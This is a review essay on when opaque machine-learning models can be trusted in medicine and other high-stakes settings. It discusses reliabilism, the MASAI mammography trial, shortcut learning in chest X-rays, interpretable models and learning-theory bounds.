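London also doubts that human experts are as transparent as the critics suppose. Patients in a clinic often differ from patients in trials, so a doctor has to judge how age or other illnesses will change a drug's effects. She draws on associations from years of practice and may be unable to list them. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues raised a more general objection, asking whether critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) rejects the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. If a radiologist says that a cluster of white specks worried her, her colleagues usually accept this, although she may have come up with the reason after making up her mind.

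Uwe Peters objected in 2023 that people who give reasons also tend to hold themselves to those reasons. A radiologist who says she recalls patients with such clusters gives her colleagues a standard to judge her by and is more likely to follow it in future. Software that generates explanations does not constrain the model in this way. A single model may also read scans in hundreds of hospitals and repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas different radiologists tend to make different mistakes. The double-standard charge is persuasive against anyone who demands a complete account of every step, which no human can give, but less so against someone who worries that a single widely used model could multiply errors.

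Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions how often people need to understand a model's inner logic. As Grote and colleagues report, she discusses how people can justify using a model without understanding that logic, but she makes exceptions for public trust and scientific discovery. The public often believes that a model is trustworthy only if someone knows its inner logic, and scientists may need that logic to find new hypotheses. Grote and colleagues doubt the exception for discovery. If a model suggests that some pattern in breast tissue precedes cancer, biologists will have to test the idea by other means, and it will not matter whether the model used the pattern.

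### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed the view into a theory of justification called computational reliabilism. He borrows from Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People who trust their eyesight in good light are justified on this account, even if they know nothing about the retina. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies the idea to algorithms and contrasts it with justification through transparency:

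| | Through transparency | Through reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **A person is justified in believing an output if** | someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path | a reliable algorithmic system produced it |
| **The support comes from** | the algorithm's inner workings, such as its functions and variables | tests, expert skills and scientific scrutiny outside the algorithm |

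A reliable system, for Durán, is one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. He means a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so a lucky streak does not count. Nobody can observe a tendency directly. Durán therefore looks for "reliability indicators", of which he lists three types:

- *Technical performance of algorithms.* This covers how developers collected the data, chose the model's settings and checked its outputs against known answers. It also covers the record of which methods have worked or failed before. One notorious failure was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
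- *Computer-based scientific practice.* Here the question is whether experts have built accepted concepts, theories and knowledge of the field into the system.
- *Social construction of reliability.* Scientists debate the outputs, compare them with what they already know and decide which errors they can tolerate.

He illustrates the list with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical knowledge for drugs. In 2020 researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The system used an effective search method and drew on established relations between genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, and the debate clarified which patients should not take it.

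Durán admits that the list is incomplete, that indicators can conflict and that none is decisive. Reliability may also vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. These concessions make the theory realistic but hard to apply. If a hospital's software has excellent test scores but its radiologists are sceptical, the theory offers no rule for weighing the scores against their doubts. It also does not provide a performance guarantee, because it does not specify how often a system must be right.

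### The regress argument

Durán's main argument against transparency concerns the tools that people use to explain opaque models. Suppose that model A classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, and that nobody can follow its steps. The argument in Durán and Jongsma then runs as follows:

1. To make A transparent, its developers build a second algorithm, P, which reports that A relied on the size, shape and colour of the mole.
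2. This report supports A's diagnosis only if P is right about A.
3. But P is also an algorithm that people cannot survey, and it may have left out variables that mattered.
4. Making P transparent would take another algorithm, which would raise the same problem.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) describe an "algorithm regress" and conclude that transparency only moves the opacity somewhere else.

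The regress does not arise for a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. Reliabilists can also stop it by testing P. Researchers could train a model to rely on a coloured sticker in the corner of each photograph and check whether P identifies the sticker. If P passed many varied tests of this kind, people would be justified, by Durán's definition, in believing its output. The argument therefore counts against the claim that all justification must come from looking inside a model, but it does not rule out relying on explanations that researchers have tested for accuracy.

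Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they propose transparency as an additional reliability indicator. They even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. In a paper abstract that he includes in a later talk, *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, Durán instead says that transparency should be abandoned as a way of justifying outputs.

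### The mammography trial as a model case

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, comes close to what London asked for. Its researchers compared AI support with the existing standard of care, on the task hospitals would use it for, and measured outcomes that matter to patients. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, they assigned 53,043 women to AI support and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

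The researchers published their results in stages. The interim analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women, checked that the new method was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim figures as 6.1 cancers found per thousand women with AI support and 5.1 without. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 19, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per thousand with AI support and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for the radiologists. The final results, published in January 2026, added the interval cancers. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93, which met the trial's margin.

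The gain in sensitivity, though it looks more impressive, depends on which cancers are counted. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together came to about 8.0 per thousand women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of cancers in both groups, so apart from chance, the difference of 1.2 per thousand consists of cancers that had not been detected in the control group by the end of the follow-up. Many would have surfaced later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused any harm, but the sensitivity figure counts those as successes too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Data on deaths from breast cancer would settle the question, but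 the published results do not include any.

The trial's guarantee applies to programmes like Sweden's, which invites most women aged 40 to 74 every eighteen months to two years. In a country that screens less often, such as Britain, where the gap is three years, more cancers would surface between rounds under either method. Hospitals can also use such software differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which software acted as an extra reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. MASAI's figures do not apply to that arrangement.

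Within these limits, the trial supports London's view well. Thousands of women had their scans read with the help of a network that nobody can fully explain, and they were at least about as well off as the women whose scans two radiologists read unaided. But at least one radiologist still read every examination, and the only thing the software decided by itself was whether a second would read it too. MASAI is therefore good evidence for relying on an unexplained model as an aid to people who can give reasons.

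### The face classifier

Computational reliabilists also need to say when a model with excellent scores should not be believed. Durán discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.954.

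Durán mistakenly takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. AUC measures how well the network ranks photographs. An AUC of 0.954 means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network will give the criminal's photograph the higher score 95.4% of the time. The share of photographs it classifies correctly also depends on where its users set the cut-off between the groups. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the cut-off that is equally accurate for both groups classifies about 88% of each correctly.

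Even 88% accuracy would be much less useful than it sounds. If police used the network on 10,000 people, 100 of whom were criminals, it would flag 88 of the criminals and 1,188 (12%) of the other 9,900 people. About 93% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

Wu and Zhang checked their result by retraining the network on photographs labelled "criminal" or "non-criminal" at random. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of chance, which suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs and had not just memorised them. They also considered lighting, camera angle and clothing, and they got similar results after changing the network's design. By many of the usual technical standards, the classifier did well.

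Durán still denies that the classifier is reliable, because developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and adjusting settings until the score looks good. His main objection is that the network is not based on anything known about crime. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang drew on no criminology or psychology that would link these to the shape of a mouth. Durán adds in his talk that the project ignores values such as the presumption of innocence. The classifier therefore fails on scientific practice and social scrutiny, whatever its technical performance. He also argues that transparency would not have helped, because a perfect account of how the network measures faces would give no reason to believe that its classifications are true.

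With this verdict, Durán still asks for some explanation of why faces should be related to crime, though he rejects the demand to explain the network's internal steps. London's examples show that this cannot be a general requirement, since doctors were right to prescribe aspirin before they could explain why it worked. Durán allows for such cases by letting researchers accept an output based on data alone once they have checked it against existing knowledge and tested it further, for instance in clinical trials.

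A supporter of testing could reject the classifier because its tests were poor, without any theory of crime. If the two sets of photographs came from different sources, people may have been photographed in different moods, and the network could have told the groups apart by their expressions. A better test would use photographs taken under identical conditions before any of the people had a conviction. But researchers would think of this test only if they suspected that the network was responding to something other than criminality. They would suspect this because they know how photographs are taken and have no reason to expect faces to reveal crimes. Such background explanations help people choose the right test, even when the test result is what justifies their verdict on the system. The case for trusting the scan reader is stronger, because radiologists already know that tumours show up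 on X-rays and a biopsy can confirm whether a woman has cancer.

### Experts who disagree and errors that are rare

Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism "presupposes what it means to provide". Two of its safeguards, the history of past uses and the judgement of experts, work only in a field where people broadly agree on how to use and assess a model. New models often upset such agreement. Judges, for example, dispute how much weight to give a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. If experts do not know when to trust a model, their trust cannot show that it is reliable.

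In their answer to earlier critics, Durán and Jongsma stress that others can add to their list of indicators or rank it. They mention measures of the uncertainty in each of a model's outputs. This answers the complaint that the list is incomplete, but a longer list could be just as circular. A stronger reply is that some fields can check outcomes without relying on anyone's opinion of the model. In MASAI, the researchers counted the cancers that appeared after screening, which would have appeared whether or not radiologists trusted the software. Courts can't make a similar check when a judge keeps a defendant in prison because of a high risk score, since nobody can find out whether that person would have reoffended outside. The objection of Grote and colleagues is therefore serious for sentencing but much less so for cancer screening.

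Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, also argued that some errors are so serious that people should stop regarding an algorithm as reliable even if it almost never makes them. A definition based on being right most of the time doesn't account for such errors. In response, Durán proposes further conditions meant to prevent them. These conditions seem right for screening software that occasionally clears an obvious tumour, but they depart from the original definition and require developers to have some idea of what the serious errors would be.

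### How far a model is like a drug

London's comparison with medicine has encouraged calls for more randomised trials of medical AI. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski treat the comparison as a source of ideas for testing models, which researchers will have to adapt. Knowledge about drugs, like knowledge about trained models, consists largely of associations, has little theory behind it and leaves the mechanism opaque. Long experience has shown that trials can establish that a drug works in spite of these features. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the shared features therefore do not imply that trials of models will succeed too.

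One such idea is that a molecule is not a treatment by itself. London and Jonathan Kimmelman had argued that drug developers gradually work out a package that includes the dose, the timing, the other treatments, the type of patient and the outcome to measure. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar package for models, which they call a learning ensemble. It records the system's purpose, the conditions under which it works (its users, equipment and data), and how well it performs and by which measures. For Transpara, it would include the rule that sends only examinations with a score of 10 to two radiologists. A hospital could use the record to check whether the package worked where researchers tested it, and then whether its own circumstances are similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski also see a use for explanation tools, which can reveal shortcuts.

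Drugs are easier to test than models in one important way, because next year's tablets will contain the same molecule as those in the trial, whereas a software company can change its product whenever it likes. MASAI's first participants joined in April 2021 and the final results appeared almost five years later, by which time a newer version might have been on sale. A model's performance can also depend on local conditions. When researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the software's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

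Defenders of testing can reply that software is much cheaper to retest than drugs are. A company can run a new version on a hundred thousand stored mammograms, and drug companies have no similar test. But such a test measures only the software, while MASAI measured how radiologists performed when using it. A version that scores better on stored images might still make radiologists less careful. Running a new randomised trial for every version would be impractical, and Grote and colleagues note that trials of machine-learning models raise methodological problems that drug trials do not.

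Regulators therefore have to decide which changes are small enough for an old trial to still apply. Chemists can test whether two tablets contain the same molecule, but there is no comparable test for two versions of a network. The versions may differ in millions of parameters and behave almost identically, or have the same average score and give different results for a particular group of patients. Knowing what the outputs depend on would help here too.

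## The view that reliance requires knowing why the system works

Critics of the testing view hold that nobody should rely on a model for serious decisions until someone knows why it works. They give four main reasons: people cannot test for everything they want from a model, only knowledge of causes shows whether success will carry over to new cases, an accurate model may be right by luck, and the people affected deserve reasons.

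"Knowing why it works" can mean two things. A radiologist may know which feature of an image raises the system's score, or why that feature is associated with cancer. She can know either without the other, and not all of the four arguments require both.

### What the specification leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, begin with systems that need no explanation, such as those that sort letters by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding. They argue that an explanation is unnecessary if errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections.

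In other cases, the need for an explanation comes from what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness, a gap between what people want and what they have specified. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do this for a requirement that nobody has written down. For example, developers might optimise a clinical system to control cholesterol and forget to ask whether patients will keep taking the drug. A bank may want a fair model for approving loans without being able to define fairness completely, and nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail.

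An explanation helps because people often recognise a fault they could not have described in advance. Few doctors would think to write "do not treat asthma as a sign of safety" into a specification, but most would object if they saw a model doing it. Doshi-Velez and Kim say only that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible. They also concede a good deal to London by making an exception for well-validated systems, since a scan reader that has done well in a trial like MASAI might qualify. Their argument applies mainly to new systems and new uses of existing ones.

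### The asthma rule

The pneumonia models that London discusses come from a project in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86 for ranking those who died above those who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each fact about a patient.

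The researchers were also testing a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. They inferred that the networks had learned this too. They knew how to correct the networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without those patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially prompt care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

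In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model, called a GA²M. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and recorded 46 facts about each. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. It calculates a patient's risk score like this:

> score = a constant + a function of each single fact + a function of each of ten pairs of facts

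Each function can be drawn as a graph, so a doctor can see, for example, how much the score rises with age. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could fix it by deleting or redrawing one graph. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. These two patterns support the incompleteness argument better than the asthma rule does, because the researchers had no prior reason to test for them.

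An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the asthma fault. The test patients had been treated the same way as the training patients, so a model that rated people with asthma as low-risk would have scored well. A larger test set would have had the same problem. Researchers could have exposed the fault by sending some patients with asthma home at random, but Caruana and colleagues point out that altering patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

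But the researchers could have tested the network more easily by switching "asthma" from yes to no in patients' records and watching the risk score go up. They could have done this for all 46 facts without looking inside the network, although they might have missed faults that depend on combinations of facts. The results would have been an explanation by Woodward's standard, because they would have shown how the output changes when one input changes. The researchers did need to learn how the network treated asthma, but they could have done so without a readable model.

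Caruana (2017) takes a stricter view in a talk. He imagines a model trained on the records of a million patients that has an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and says it is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

### Carrying success over to new cases

The pneumonia data had another hidden problem. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients, because staff entered zero when they had not measured it or when they assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. If a hospital began to enter every patient's real heart rate, the model would receive numbers unlike any in its training data, and its test score would not show how it would perform on them.

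Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, argues that every model fitted to past cases has this weakness, and that people need explanations to go beyond those cases. Astronomers, for example, can predict that the Sun will die, although nobody has seen it happen. Habaraduwa adopts the physicist David Deutsch's view that good explanations are hard to vary. The Greek myth that explains the seasons by a marriage contract for Demeter's daughter would work equally well with a different goddess or a different contract. A precise scientific theory is much harder to adjust when the evidence goes against it.

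The claim that *only* explanations carry over to new cases is too strong. Developers have extrapolated scaling laws over long ranges without knowing why the curves have that shape. But they cannot say where the curves will stop holding, and with a good explanation they might be able to.

One of Habaraduwa's examples also shows that prediction and explanation can work together. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the asteroid Ceres after 22 observations, and Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by fitting an equation with six unknowns to those observations. Habaraduwa treats this as prediction without explanation, but Gauss's equation came from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. A flexible curve drawn through the same 22 points would probably have sent astronomers to the wrong part of the sky.

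Habaraduwa adds that a readable model may not provide a good explanation either. A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, shows which cut-offs it uses but not why they matter. Similarly, the asthma graph showed Caruana and colleagues that their model lowered the risk score for asthma. They knew from how hospitals worked that the reason was intensive care. They needed to know both what the model did and why to judge whether it would be safe for patients who had not yet received any care.

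### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020 many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learned. In the usual training data, the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, while the 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

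The networks did well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop. It also occurred in simpler models, and it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

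DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show which side of the body is which. To test whether the markers affected the output, they swapped them between positive and negative images. Inserting a marker common in positive images raised the networks' estimate of the chance that the patient had COVID-19, and raised it more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the estimate. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

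Here a better test showed that there was a fault, since performance dropped sharply on the Spanish images before anyone had looked at a saliency map. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work in many hospitals. For example, technicians often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, but usually X-ray patients who can stand from back to front. A network can recognise this difference in any hospital. If more of the COVID-19 patients are bedridden, it can score well in a new hospital without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation tools should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients.

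Their evidence supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. They showed that the markers mattered by swapping the markers themselves. This is a test of behaviour, so the result holds whether or not saliency maps are generally accurate, which is disputed. The maps were useful because they suggested what to swap.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any particular model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method revealed shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. However, researchers have to think of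 a shortcut before they can build a detector for it. Collecting more images does not necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few models fit for clinical use.

### Being right by luck

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that doctors should not trust a hospital's COVID-19 model that relies partly on how patients stand, even if it is right most of the time, because they would not *know* that its outputs were correct. He compares them to someone who looks at a clock that has stopped at 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. The person has a true belief and a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but does not know the time. In a second example, a court blames the Blue Bus company for a crash only because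 the company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The court is probably right, but it does not know who was responsible.

The argument runs as follows:

1. To trust a model is to accept its outputs without further inquiry.
2. People should accept something without further inquiry only if they are in a position to know it.
3. People know something only if their belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers call this condition safety.
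4. If a model relies on a shortcut, its output could easily have been false, because a healthy patient who stood in the same way might have received the same diagnosis.
5. So people should not trust such a model, however accurate it is.

Safety depends on where a model is used as well as on the model itself. Vandenburgh imagines a model that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Where SARS is very rare, this hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the model's correct COVID-19 diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS, whom the model would have misdiagnosed.

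The argument shows that average accuracy is not enough for knowledge, but it does not show that people must understand the model. Vandenburgh himself gives an example in which using the wrong feature does no harm. A model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5. Since *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1, the model is always right, even though an explanation tool could fairly report that *y* affects the calculation.

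People can also test for safety directly. To check whether a bird classifier relies on the background, they can replace a gull with a warbler, keep the water behind it and see whether the answer changes. But they have to decide which changes to try, and Vandenburgh admits that there is no simple measure of which situations are similar. If a patient moves a few centimetres, almost every pixel of the X-ray changes, although the situation is nearly the same. To choose sensible variations, a tester has to know how X-rays are made and what might differ between patients.

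The second step of the argument is doubtful for screening. Doctors often act on probabilities, as when they call a woman back for further tests because she might have cancer, before they know that she does. An insurer could also reasonably use the 80% figure to set the Blue Bus company's premiums. The figure seems inadequate in court because the court is about to hold a particular company responsible, and the company can fairly ask for evidence about this crash. The objection may therefore concern fairness more than knowledge.

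### Reasons for the people affected

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that a reliable model can justify a belief even if nobody can explain the model, just as an expert birdwatcher can be justified in identifying a flycatcher without being able to say how she did it. But they deny that reliability alone can justify decisions that change people's lives, such as refusing a loan or keeping someone in prison. They argue that the person affected must be able to contest such a decision, and that somebody must be accountable for it.

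A prisoner with a high risk score cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. The score reflects how often people with similar records were arrested again, and it does not show why this prisoner in particular would be. Smart and colleagues nevertheless think demands to explain the model are probably misplaced when the question is what to believe. They want institutions to surround the model with carefully designed human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

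Such procedures would sometimes work without an explanation. If the prisoner's file contains another man's conviction, a list of the model's inputs is enough to reveal the error, and officials can correct it and run the model again. But if the file is accurate and the score is high because of the prisoner's neighbourhood, he can object to this only if he learns that his neighbourhood raised the score. A right to contest a decision therefore requires some explanation of what affected it, even if nobody can describe the network's internal steps.

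Patients may care less about explanations than prisoners do. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, mentions a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to favor explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This fits London's claim that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about how it works.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model does not help patients unless doctors use it well. Experts tend to ignore software they find opaque, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque model is right in 92%, but doctors follow it only half the time, while a readable model is right in 90% and they follow it nine times out of ten. If their choice to follow a model is unrelated to whether it is right, they will be correct in 86% of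 cases with the opaque model and 89% with the readable one. Hatherley and colleagues say that a blanket preference for accuracy could therefore be a "lethal prejudice", the phrase London had used for a blanket preference for simpler models.

Researchers can run a trial to find out how doctors respond to a model. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who used opaque software found more cancers. The argument is therefore a good reason to test doctors and software together, as London also recommends, but it does not rule out opaque models. Hatherley and colleagues agree that such models could substantially benefit patients.

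### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, in which case a hospital would not have to choose between accuracy and explanation. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she calls the trade-off a myth and thinks nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no readable model can match it. She argues that readable models can even become more accurate, because people who understand a model's results can improve the data and try again. She also objects to adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards, since these only approximate what the model does.

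The evidence is good for tabular data, in which each column has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost, the two opaque methods here, combine the outputs of many decision trees. The figures are AUCs:

| Method | Can people read it? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
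|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA²M | Yes, as graphs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M did best on the first task and practically tied for best on the second. The comparison does not include a new neural network, but the network from the 1990s beat logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the GA²M. The choice of readable model also matters, because a hospital that knew only logistic regression would have had to give up some accuracy for readability.

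Even a model of this kind is hard to read in full when it has too many graphs. A doctor can look through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but the data on returning patients had thousands of columns. People could read any one graph in a model built on that data, though few would read them all.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a graph for each pixel would be useless. Rudin and Joanna Radin cite several studies in which researchers built readable steps into deep networks without losing much accuracy. One such network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and bases its answer on the resemblances. A user can see that the network matched a bird's head in the new image to one in a training image. But the network computes the resemblance through many opaque layers, so the user may not know whether it matched the shape, the colour or the lighting.

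For text, the evidence so far is against Rudin. All the leading language models are opaque, and no readable model comes close to them at writing code or answering general questions. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of the connections set to zero, to make the remaining ones easier to trace. Removing more connections made the models easier to understand but less capable. This evidence doesn't refute Rudin's rule, which would still allow a hospital to use a large language model for a task that no readable model can do, but the rule gives little guidance on how far to trust that model.

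### The alchemy dispute

Machine-learning researchers argued publicly about these questions in December 2017 at NIPS, the field's main conference. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won an award for an influential older paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers were relying more and more on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists seem to have made many useful discoveries. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi wrote that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but that AI had become too important to society for such methods.

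Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but argued that inventing new methods is also an important goal. He added that in the history of technology, working devices have almost always come before the theory. He compared researchers who use only methods they understand to someone who looks for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

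The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. The next year, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run sanity tests on the results. This approach resembles Durand and Lesley's. LeCun's history supports building things before a theory exists, but it does not show that people should rely on them for serious purposes in the meantime. Steam boilers, for example, exploded regularly while engineers were learning how to make them safe.

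Nguyen attributes deep learning's resemblance to alchemy to the fact that researchers often cannot tell whether a network behaves strangely because of single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data. Biologists can usually tell whether to look for an answer in molecules, cells or organs. He doubts that a lack of theory explains the resemblance, since medicine and neuroscience also have large gaps in their theories and nobody calls them alchemy.

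Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful. They admit that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. But they accept much the same history as LeCun and draw encouragement from it, because steam engines led to thermodynamics and aeroplanes to a better theory of flight. They list five signs that a theory is on its way:

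- Researchers can solve the mathematics of learning completely for some simplified networks.
- The mathematics also becomes simpler in limiting cases, such as networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer.
- Simple laws, including scaling laws, describe some overall results of training.
- Researchers can increasingly separate out the effects of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step.
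- Different networks trained on different tasks show some of the same behaviour.

Some of this work is already useful. Nguyen notes that the theory of very wide networks has let developers predict how the best learning rate changes with a model's size, so they can find a good setting on a small model and transfer it to a large one. He adds that no theory yet predicts when a network will remain reliable on new kinds of input.

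Simon and colleagues call the future theory "learning mechanics". It would mostly describe averages and overall quantities, and they prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to strict limits on the worst case. They leave the detailed study of particular networks to mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out the procedure a trained network has learned to carry out. They hope the two fields will support each other, as physics and biology do.

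The researchers on the pneumonia project could see that the pattern linking asthma with survival was dangerous only by knowing how hospitals treated people with asthma. Even a complete theory of learning would not have shown them this. The pattern was real in the hospital records, and a good theory would have predicted that the networks would learn it.

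## The view that guarantees should be derived from an account of the mechanism

Engineers calculate how far a steel beam will sag from an account of why beams bend, and they use the result to certify the beam. Some researchers hope to get guarantees for trained models in the same way. They regard a theorem as the strongest possible guarantee because it covers every case that meets its conditions, including cases nobody has tested. They also think that proving useful theorems about large networks will require understanding how the networks work.

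The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, aims to derive guarantees about a system from an account of its mechanism. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the group's research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

### Bounds from learning theory

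Some theorems concern training in general and do not require anyone to look inside a network. Suppose that developers choose one model from *M* candidates by comparing them on *m* training examples. A poor candidate may do well on the examples by luck, and with more candidates it becomes more likely that at least one of them is lucky. Statistical learning theory allows for this. If the examples are a random sample of the cases the model will meet, then except with a small probability *p*, every candidate's true error rate is at most

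> error rate on the training examples + √[(ln *M* + ln(1/*p*)) / (2*m*)]

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and *p* set at 5%, the second term is 0.022. A model that gets 3% of the training examples wrong will therefore get at most 5.2% of new cases wrong. A million candidates would raise the term only to 0.029.

For a neural network, however, every possible setting of the parameters is a candidate. A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 52.8 million settings. If developers train it on 50,000 images, the second term is about 19, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate on new images is at most about 1,900%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. Subtler measures of how rich a family of models is usually give vacuous bounds for large networks too. One such measure is the VC dimension, the largest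 number of examples that models in the family can label in every possible way.

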